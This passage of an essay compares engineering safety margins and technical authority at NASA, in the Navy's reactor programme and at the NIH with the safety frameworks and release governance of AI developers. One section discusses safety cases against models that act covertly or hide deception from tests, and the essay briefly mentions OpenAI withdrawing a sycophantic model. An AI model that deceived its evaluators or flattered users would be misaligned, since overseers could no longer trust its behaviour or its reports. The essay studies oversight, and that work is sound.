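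Feynman compared the O-rings with a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to stand three times its expected load, in case the traffic is heavier than they thought or the steel has hidden flaws. If ordinary traffic then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed under the load it was built for. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, and Feynman called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong".

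The officials' calculation resembles the margin formula, with a full radius as the erosion the ring could withstand and a third of a radius as the erosion it would undergo. But the third was only the erosion seen on an earlier flight. A proper calculation needs the most erosion that could occur on any flight, which nobody knew because nobody understood why the erosion varied so much. A factor of safety is a reserve against surprises in a process that engineers otherwise understand, but the officials based theirs on how far unexpected erosion had happened to go.

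NASA had a mathematical model of the O-ring erosion, which its engineers had adjusted to match the observed depth of a third of the ring's radius. Feynman pointed out that they had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, and that some data points were twice as high as the curve. Even without the other uncertainties, that scatter meant the erosion could have reached two thirds of the radius.

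An engineer with authority over the O-rings would have done better to ignore the ratio and apply the simpler requirement that the rings not erode. That requirement contains no margin, and the rings had already violated it by eroding in flight. If a company claimed a margin for an AI model, an overseer could make the same check by asking whether the developers had allowed for the behaviour or had discovered it and then measured it.

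A margin can also be correct but concern the wrong kind of failure. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that engineers want the core to keep a shape that water can cool after an accident. The 2,200 °F limit on cladding temperature was always a stand-in for that goal. US plant owners now want to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in the reactor for longer. In an accident, fuel used for that long may crumble, move around inside the cladding and spill out of it. A cladding temperature safely below the limit would not show where the fragments had gone. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC's July proposal includes new requirements for this problem.

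## Whether standards create authority or authority creates standards

The space shuttle programme had thousands of requirements, but its engineers had little power to enforce them. The US Navy's reactor programme had a powerful technical authority before anyone had written a standard for a reactor. Both cases count against the first premise, that technical authority comes from power over written requirements, because an organisation with many requirements should then have strong technical authority and an organisation without any should have none.

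### Three thousand waivers

Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on the shuttle. It rated 4,222 of them as capable of destroying the shuttle and killing its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

NASA granted a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a critical part, and any spacecraft has some parts whose failure would be fatal, so the number of waivers is less alarming than it looks. It is more worrying that for over 1,100 of them, nobody had checked in a decade whether the original reasons still held. NASA had detailed requirements for its hardware but very few for granting exceptions. As early as 1988, a committee that studied the process after the Challenger accident found no consistent criteria for approving or rejecting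 a waiver.

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, which gave it a kind of veto on paper. But the programme paid for its safety support and decided how much to buy. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

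### How NASA came to accept falling foam

The requirements for the shuttle's external fuel tank prohibited it from shedding debris from its critical zone, except for the normal wearing away of its insulation in the heat of ascent. The designers therefore assumed that only tiny fragments would hit the orbiter. They required the orbiter's heat protection to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

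On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-shield tiles so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for flight if they had known this would happen. But Columbia had landed safely, and the shuttles kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss in photographs from 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

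Once NASA managers declared a problem an "in-flight anomaly", a named part of the agency was supposed to solve it before the next launch or prove that it was not dangerous. In 1983 a large piece of foam came off the ramp near one of the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter's tiles, without fixing what had made the foam come off. After more foam came off in 1992, one office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an accepted risk, while another closed the same problem by saying that it wasn't a safety issue. That year was also the first time NASA launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open.

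In October 2002 the ramp lost a piece of foam, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which struck one of the booster rockets. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended declaring an anomaly. Programme managers instead assigned an "action", which did not have to be completed before the next flight. Its deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

The safety office did not resist and presented an estimate that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on, but the calculation left out three known losses. The Board later found that foam had come off that ramp on about 10% of flights. The head of safety questioned the programme's reasoning before the next launch, and those at the meeting settled on calling the foam an accepted risk.

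The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *NASA Cultures*, compares this history with the O-ring erosion that destroyed Challenger. The design specifications allowed neither problem. In both cases, engineers accepted one occurrence, which became the precedent for accepting the next. Because they had followed every procedure, they also believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. If Vaughan is right, a large body of rules can weaken the case for refusing to launch, because people start to treat compliance with procedure as evidence that the hardware is safe.

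NASA did stop flights for plainly dangerous defects, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Its requirements therefore had some force, but not enough when the danger was ambiguous, which is when an overseer most needs support.

### The burden on the Debris Assessment Team

Foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. NASA formed a Debris Assessment Team, which asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, but shuttle managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers then had to prove that a danger existed without the images that could have shown it.

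The engineers who assessed the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia relied partly on Crater, a computer model that Boeing's engineers used to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The Boeing engineers who ran it were new to the job, and no one asked their more experienced colleagues in California for help. The team's slides mentioned that the foam was far outside the range of the test data, but only at the bottom of a page whose title suggested that the model tended to overestimate damage. The senior mission managers heard the briefing as a three-minute agenda item.

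An engineer with technical authority could have rejected the Crater result simply because nobody had validated the model for debris of that size. The team could only try to persuade managers, who had decided before the analysis began that foam was a maintenance problem. Fourteen years earlier, when debris struck the shuttle Atlantis, Mission Control had told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. NASA's staff could respond well to a debris strike, but in 2003 nothing required the managers to let them.

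A private company could easily repeat NASA's mistake. If its product managers decide whether a test result counts as a violation, they can avoid the consequences of breaching a strict written threshold by giving the result a milder name. This is presumably why recommendation R7.5-1 gave engineers outside the programme the power to decide what was an anomaly. Written thresholds are still useful. The Board could identify exactly which requirement the foam had broken, and a company with nothing in writing would be harder to hold to account.

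### A reactor programme that wrote its own rules

In 1946 a small group of naval officers under Captain Hyman Rickover went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how nuclear energy could power a submarine. Rickover told Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979) that no standards, design guides or codes existed when the design studies began, so the programme had to develop them. Its first power reactor was running within seven years.

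Rickover had authority before he had standards. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. According to CSBA, a defence think tank, he used the two posts to draft the requirement for a nuclear submarine, and the head of the Navy signed it in August 1949.

Rickover wrote the most cautious requirements where he knew least. He told Congress that a new field needs conservative designs because they leave room for unforeseen effects. He cooled his reactors with ordinary water, whose properties were well known, and preferred materials with a record in similar uses. His engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances rather than average ones. They also built a version of the plant on land and tested it under the sudden changes in power it would face at sea.

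This fits poorly with the premise that requirements rest on settled knowledge, since Rickover's margins were large partly because his knowledge was poor. A defender of the premise could reply that much was already known about water and steel, and that Rickover deliberately stayed close to what was known. Rickover said that nuclear power was almost entirely an engineering problem, not a physics problem. An AI developer has fewer well-understood parts to rely on.

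People often urged him to make submarines lighter by cutting the radiation shielding, and he had the authority to say no. He calculated that removing 100 tons would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but expose its crew to ten times as much radiation, so he refused. By 1979 he was responsible for the programme's 153 reactors, and it had never had a reactor accident.

Rickover's independence was unusual because he was responsible for building the reactors as well as for their safety. By NASA's present definition, he was not independent of the project. He thought that if responsibility were divided, nobody would have it. Outside bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, did review the safety of his ships. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) says he also knew that even a small accident would give his opponents an excuse to remove him. The chief executive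 of an AI company also has both roles, but may have less to fear from a mistake. OpenAI, for example, continued operating after it withdrew its sycophantic model in 2025.

Much of Rickover's power came from outside the Navy. The foreword calls Congress "the real source of his power". In 1953 the Navy declined to promote him to admiral, which would have forced him to retire, but the Senate held up the whole promotion list until the Navy gave way. He also controlled very large contracts. Steven Krahn, a former engineer on his staff, explains in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the programme set the standards and approved detailed specifications for whatever it bought. Its engineers had to be as good as the contractors' best, or they would have depended on the contractors' proposals.

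Those contractors included Westinghouse and General Electric, so private companies have worked under an authority that was still writing its standards. But that authority was also their customer and could have hired other companies, so the case is much weaker evidence that a company would accept such an authority over its own products if no customer or government insisted on it.

### Restricting submarines before writing the requirements

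On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) gives the most probable cause as a failed seawater pipe that flooded the engine room. Without waiting for that finding, the U.S. Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines until it could understand the loss.

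The Navy began work on a new safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Eccles dates its formal establishment to 20 December 1963. Each submarine had to stay within depth and manoeuvring limits until the Navy had independently recertified it.

The Navy could impose the restriction without a standard because water pressure rises in proportion to depth. Shallower dives put less pressure on every pipe, so the Navy could be confident they were safer without knowing which pipe had failed. An AI company can also restrict a model, for example by releasing it to fewer people or giving it fewer permissions, but it would usually know less precisely how much danger the restriction removed.

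The Navy needed the requirements once captains wanted to dive deep again. Without them, it would have had to keep the depth limits forever or lift them on a hunch. Without a standard, an overseer can still refuse approval, but has trouble telling the project team what it must do to get it. That may be a more serious problem than having no grounds for refusing, because a team with no way to satisfy an overseer will try to get rid of the overseer.

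SUBSAFE covers only part of submarine safety. *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) identifies the Navy's deputy commander for ship design as the authority over its technical requirements. A programme manager who wants an exception needs approval from both that authority and the separate organisation that verifies compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted very few exceptions.

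The US lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees shipbuilding. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Nobody knows why Scorpion sank, and submarine design and training changed in other ways too, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement.

The Navy owned its submarines and could order their captains to stay shallow. It was also competing with the Soviet fleet, which suggests that an organisation can hold back despite competition. But it acted only after 129 people had died. A company that wants to restrict a product before any accident has to do so on weaker evidence.

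### Refusing experiments while the hazard was in dispute

Biologists restricted their own work before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Others thought this far-fetched, and there was hardly any evidence either way. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and worked out how research could resume.

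The participants agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of each experiment's danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, had already set up a committee on the subject, and it issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and called for weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. They also prohibited some experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins.

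Scientists had ranked the dangers largely by judgement, but the rules still had force. The director of the NIH made the decisions with advice from the committee, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that they had cloned an insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified piece.

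The NIH could also find out whether it was being too strict. In one set of tests, researchers in a high-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s as such evidence accumulated. Shuttle managers, by contrast, relaxed about the foam because flights had ended safely, not because anyone had tested the danger.

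The episode is good evidence that a body can refuse risky work while experts still disagree about the risk, but it is poor evidence that such a body can control private companies, because the NIH's power came from its grants. Companies that paid for their own research could ignore the guidelines, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made compliance a legal requirement regardless of who funded the work.

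### The Orion heat shield

NASA faced a disputed judgement before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. The heat shield on their capsule, Orion, is made of Avcoat, which is supposed to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* describes how cracks and pockets of gas beneath the surface blew out chunks of the charred layer on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022.

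NASA had requirements for the shield, but none specified how well engineers had to understand such a flaw before people could fly. Engineers spent nearly two years on tests and analysis. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, they examined pieces of the returned shield and exposed material to extreme heat in an arc jet, a facility that imitates re-entry. In December 2024 NASA announced that the shield had lost charred material because gas had become trapped in parts that were not porous enough. The more porous parts had not lost material in the same way. NASA decided to keep the existing shield for Artemis II and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. It did not fly a second empty capsule to test the explanation.

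The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He argued that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. Camarda had left the agency and held no technical authority, so he could only try to persuade those who did. NASA's rules on residual risk required its technical authorities to agree to the flight, but the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, also reviewed the question. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Isaacman declared "full confidence" in the shield in January, after briefings from senior leaders and a half-day review with outside experts.

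The crew returned safely. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little charred material missing from the shield's edge, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. NASA later counted nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I, as Lausson reports in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

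A safe landing is weak evidence that the decision was right. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in fifty would also have expected the crew to come home, and the shuttle had flown 112 times before the foam destroyed Columbia. The amount of damage is better evidence, because NASA found that it matched the results of the arc-jet tests. This gave the engineers some grounds for saying they understood the problem, which they had never had for the foam. Still, this was only one flight, it relied on a less demanding assumption about the same material, and NASA plans to change the shield for later missions.

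Isaacman's position was close to that of an AI company's chief executive. He was responsible for both the schedule and safety, he heard from people who disagreed, and he had to use his judgment because no number could settle the decision. A company could easily copy the half-day review. But the review does not show that critics could have stopped the flight, and the evidence they discussed included pieces of a shield that had failed.

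### Where the authority came from

A defender of the first premise can reply that these organisations had other sources of power. Rickover had a legal mandate and friends in Congress, the Navy could give orders, and the NIH could withhold money. They also dealt with things they could test, such as pipes, reactors and mice. A head of safety at an AI company usually has no comparable power, and the available tests are less trustworthy.

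This reply is good, but it gives up the first premise. If law, command or money made these refusals binding, then written requirements did not. An AI company's safety staff might need stronger backing more urgently than a codified standard. A legislature or a major customer could provide that backing before anyone learned to measure a model's margin of safety.

Customers can have work checked independently without taking it over. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, checks rockets for the US Air Force and issues a letter verifying that each is ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, so the checks probably do not explain the whole gap.

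Testing also shows an authority when to revise its decisions. The Navy could recertify a submarine, and the NIH could loosen a rule that had proved too strict. Both soon had written requirements. The Navy created SUBSAFE within nine months of setting its depth limits, and the NIH issued its guidelines about two years after the biologists' appeal. These cases suggest that an authority can begin without standards and soon produce them, but we can't infer from them how long one could last if it never produced any.

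Rickover's opponents in the Navy could not remove him by themselves. A company's head of safety usually has no outside body to turn to if the board takes the veto back.

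## What frontier AI developers have written down, and who can waive it

In late 2026, a head of safety who wanted to refuse a release could cite standards bodies' guidance on managing AI, laws passed by California and the European Union, and the main developers' own safety policies. The third premise, that frontier AI has no codified requirements, therefore depends on whether any of these documents specifies how safe a model has to be.

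A performance standard specifies what a product must withstand or achieve. For example, NASA requires a safety factor of 1.4 for metal parts. A process standard instead specifies the steps the maker must take.

| Document or rule | Kind | Does it fix a level of performance? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation | Process standard | No. The organisation sets its own objectives |
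| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary process guidance | No. The organisation decides how much risk to tolerate |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Legal duty | No. The developer describes how it will manage catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A way of meeting duties under the EU AI Act | No. The developer decides which risks are acceptable |
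| Capability thresholds | Company rule | Only for the ability that triggers stronger safeguards |
| Required safeguards | Company rule | Rarely. Most call for a strong argument or a sufficient reduction in risk |

The process standards give an overseer modest help. If a team skips a risk assessment that the company's procedures call for, the overseer can refuse to sign until the team does it. But once the team has done the assessment, the overseer has no figure to compare the result with, however alarming it is.

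### What the law adds

A developer can't repeal a law, so legal duties are harder to escape than a company policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company's older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher threshold for severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

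These figures define which harms count, but not how likely such a harm can be before the company has to hold a model back. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, with what it calls "safety margins". It also promises to write down its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. An overseer could use that list, because a condition that everyone agreed on before the release is hard to dismiss afterwards.

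The law can also lead a company to address a risk that it has dropped from its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, on the grounds that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A year later "harmful manipulation" was one of the four risk categories in the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators. OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and it has defined risk levels for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

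Company policies like these came before the AI laws in California, New York and the EU. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for those laws. Rickover's engineers also wrote the first reactor standards while building the reactors. But their standards specified what a reactor had to do, whereas the AI laws mostly require a company to have a procedure and let the company set the numbers.

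### Numbers for abilities, words for safeguards

Some capability thresholds are quite precise. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold at a doubling in the rate of AI progress, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

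When a model passes such a threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards, whereas a reactor design fails if its fuel cladding gets too hot. The requirements for these safeguards are worded much more loosely than the thresholds. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely.

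OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score counts as a pass. These choices resemble a performance standard, except that the company makes them for a particular deployment, when it may already have a good idea of how the safeguard will score. Such a pass mark protects an overseer less than NASA's 1.4 factor of safety does.

One of OpenAI's rules is much firmer. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An overseer can then cite the lack of a standard as the reason to stop, although someone at OpenAI must first conclude that the model has reached the threshold. The US Navy did something similar when it kept its submarines shallow until it had worked out how to certify them for deeper water.

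### Who decides at OpenAI

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to know who wrote a requirement, who judged whether the shuttle met it, and who could waive it. At OpenAI, the chief executive ultimately has authority over all three, subject to the company's board.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, conducts the first review. It reads a report on what a model can do and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If so, it reviews a second report on the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

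If the group recommends a delay because a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and its safeguards are too easy to get around, the leadership can reject the recommendation, accept the remaining risk and release the model. It can even decide without the group's participation, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent a committee from blocking a decision by never finishing its review. But the clause also lets the leadership set aside its duty to consult its safety experts whenever it likes.

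The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. Before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme likewise controlled its own requirements and waivers.

Above the leadership is the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee. Some press reports say this committee has "final authority" over releases. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) has the committee oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns have been addressed. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board". Neither document uses the phrase "final authority" or makes clear that the committee could stop a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

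The board's power to delay a release still binds the managers responsible for the product. Its weakness is that once OpenAI's leadership has approved a model, the company releases it unless the board intervenes, and the board learns about the safety tests mainly from briefings by the same leadership.

### When a rival ignores the rules

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards that it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

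- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

The clause still appears to be in force. When OpenAI (2026) announced its document for regulators in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has no clause about rivals and refers to the framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. In August, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages, noticed that OpenAI's safety page had stopped featuring the 2025 framework. But OpenAI had reorganised the page, so the change does not show that it withdrew the policy.

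Like a waiver, the clause would let OpenAI proceed without meeting its original requirement, and OpenAI would have to account for doing so. It would also have to tell the public, which NASA's waivers do not generally require. The differences are larger, though. A waiver excuses one part or one flight and leaves the requirement in place for the next, while OpenAI's clause lowers the requirement across a whole area of capability. A NASA project manager also can't grant a waiver alone, whereas the leadership that wants to release the model would make the final decision to use the clause.

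The grounds for a waiver also differ. An engineer who asks NASA for one has to explain why a particular strut will hold at less than the required strength. Pointing out that another company flies with weaker struts would not help, but OpenAI would be relying on that kind of comparison with another company.

There is still a case for it. A weak strut endangers its spacecraft whatever other manufacturers build, but a terrorist looking for help with a weapon can choose the least protected model on the market. If a poorly protected model is already available, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may frustrate honest biologists while protecting hardly anyone. This argument is much weaker for a model that might do harm on its own initiative, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. The first condition should rule out such cases, but only if the people applying it distinguish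 them from misuse.

OpenAI's reviewers can take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release could therefore make the same safeguards look adequate, and the framework would not require OpenAI to announce that anything had changed.

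### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives more formal power to an employee, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the July 2026 policy, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret the policy's wording.

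Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer both have to approve it, and together they make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. If both approvals are required, the officer can block a decision the chief executive wants, even with no performance standard to cite. That would be a counterexample to the strong form of the argument, which holds that this is impossible. But the wording does not prove that such a refusal would last, and an officer who needs the chief executive's goodwill may never attempt one.

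The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board. Unlike OpenAI's framework, this process keeps the final decision about the rules away from the people who run releases.

There are no waivers in NASA's sense, which a project must obtain before it deviates. Anthropic promises either to keep its precautions in line with its latest Risk Report or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. The officer may well hear of a deviation earlier, but readers outside the company might not learn of it until months after it began.

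Anthropic has tended to change rules that it found hard to keep. Its policy log, Anthropic (2026), records that the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline in the policy's first year. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a sensible reason, but a waiver would have excused the delay and kept the deadline. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

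Anthropic made the biggest change to its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

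Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Neither commitment covers the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, although it did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

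Like OpenAI, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies have already created. But if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust as well as the chief executive and the officer. This is the closest either company comes to NASA's rule that a project can't excuse itself from a requirement. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. The officer interprets the policy, so the officer probably makes that decision, which could limit the officer's own authority and the chief executive's.

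Outsiders can comment on whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but they can't decide it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, basing this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

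The two judgements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But there is no shared test for this threshold like the formula for a strut's margin. Two competent reviewers of the same model can disagree in good faith about whether a threshold applies, and Anthropic's own reading prevails for its models. In February, Anthropic had already admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

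Google DeepMind also writes the requirements its own models must meet. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of DeepMind's policy, which covers more kinds of risk and changes how the company assesses them.

### Arguments in place of standards

Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require. It now considers such lists too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. This brings its policy close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

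Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

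The format gives an overseer two of the advantages of a standard: a written record and a burden of proof on the developer. The overseer can refuse simply because a step in the argument is missing or poorly supported.

It doesn't settle how good the argument has to be. Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence, taken alone, would halve the odds that a model is hiding something. If they are independent, together they cut the odds to a sixteenth. If all four would miss the same kind of deception, the odds are still only halved. A reviewer has to estimate where the odds fall between these extremes, and then decide whether they are low enough to release the model.

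Safety arguments in older industries usually have a fixed target, such as the UK nuclear risk limits in the 2026 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues. US reactor owners also have set rules for calculating risk. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of either, so a developer who writes a safety case still lacks a standard, now for judging the argument about the model rather than the model itself. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy, warning that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best remedy would probably be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

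Anthropic has begun inviting outside reviewers, but it notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such work. About once a year, it also commissions a review of whether it has followed its own policy. This review covers procedure but not whether the company's decisions were right.

### The White House accord

The first minimum standards shared by several developers may come from a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

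The companies have until 31 January 2027 to establish minimum standards for their internal controls, and had not yet done so in early December 2026. Internal controls are a company's arrangements for checking its own work, such as who must approve a release and what records they keep. The standards will therefore probably cover process without specifying how safe a model must be. They could still help a head of safety. For example, if they required all six companies to obtain a safety officer's written approval before a release, a chief executive under time pressure could not quietly drop the requirement.

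In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that legislation go further by requiring risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and by limiting how fast AI may improve itself. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would be closer to a performance standard than anything the companies have adopted, because a regulator could in principle measure whether a company had exceeded it.

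The accord also provides for outside auditors. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, argues that the accord has a serious loophole and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, but auditors do need a standard to audit against. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), a month before the minimum standards are due.

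## Whether an AI model's behaviour can be given a safety margin

An auditor applying a safety factor like NASA's 1.4 to an AI model would need to know what the model is for, what conditions it will face, and how it will behave in them. Engineers usually know these things about a strut. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody could know them about a sufficiently general AI. If he is right, and if binding requirements must rest on measured margins, as the second premise holds, AI companies may never have such requirements.

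### Byrnes and Achiam on specifications

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who complained in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that clever people had ever made. The call for hundreds of pages of specifications came a year later.

Byrnes starts from the work of colleagues at the engineering firm. When they built a sensor, they knew it had to report one quantity at a fixed interval, within stated limits on noise and drift. Some of them built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test the component there, but they understood it and its surroundings well enough that it worked the first time.

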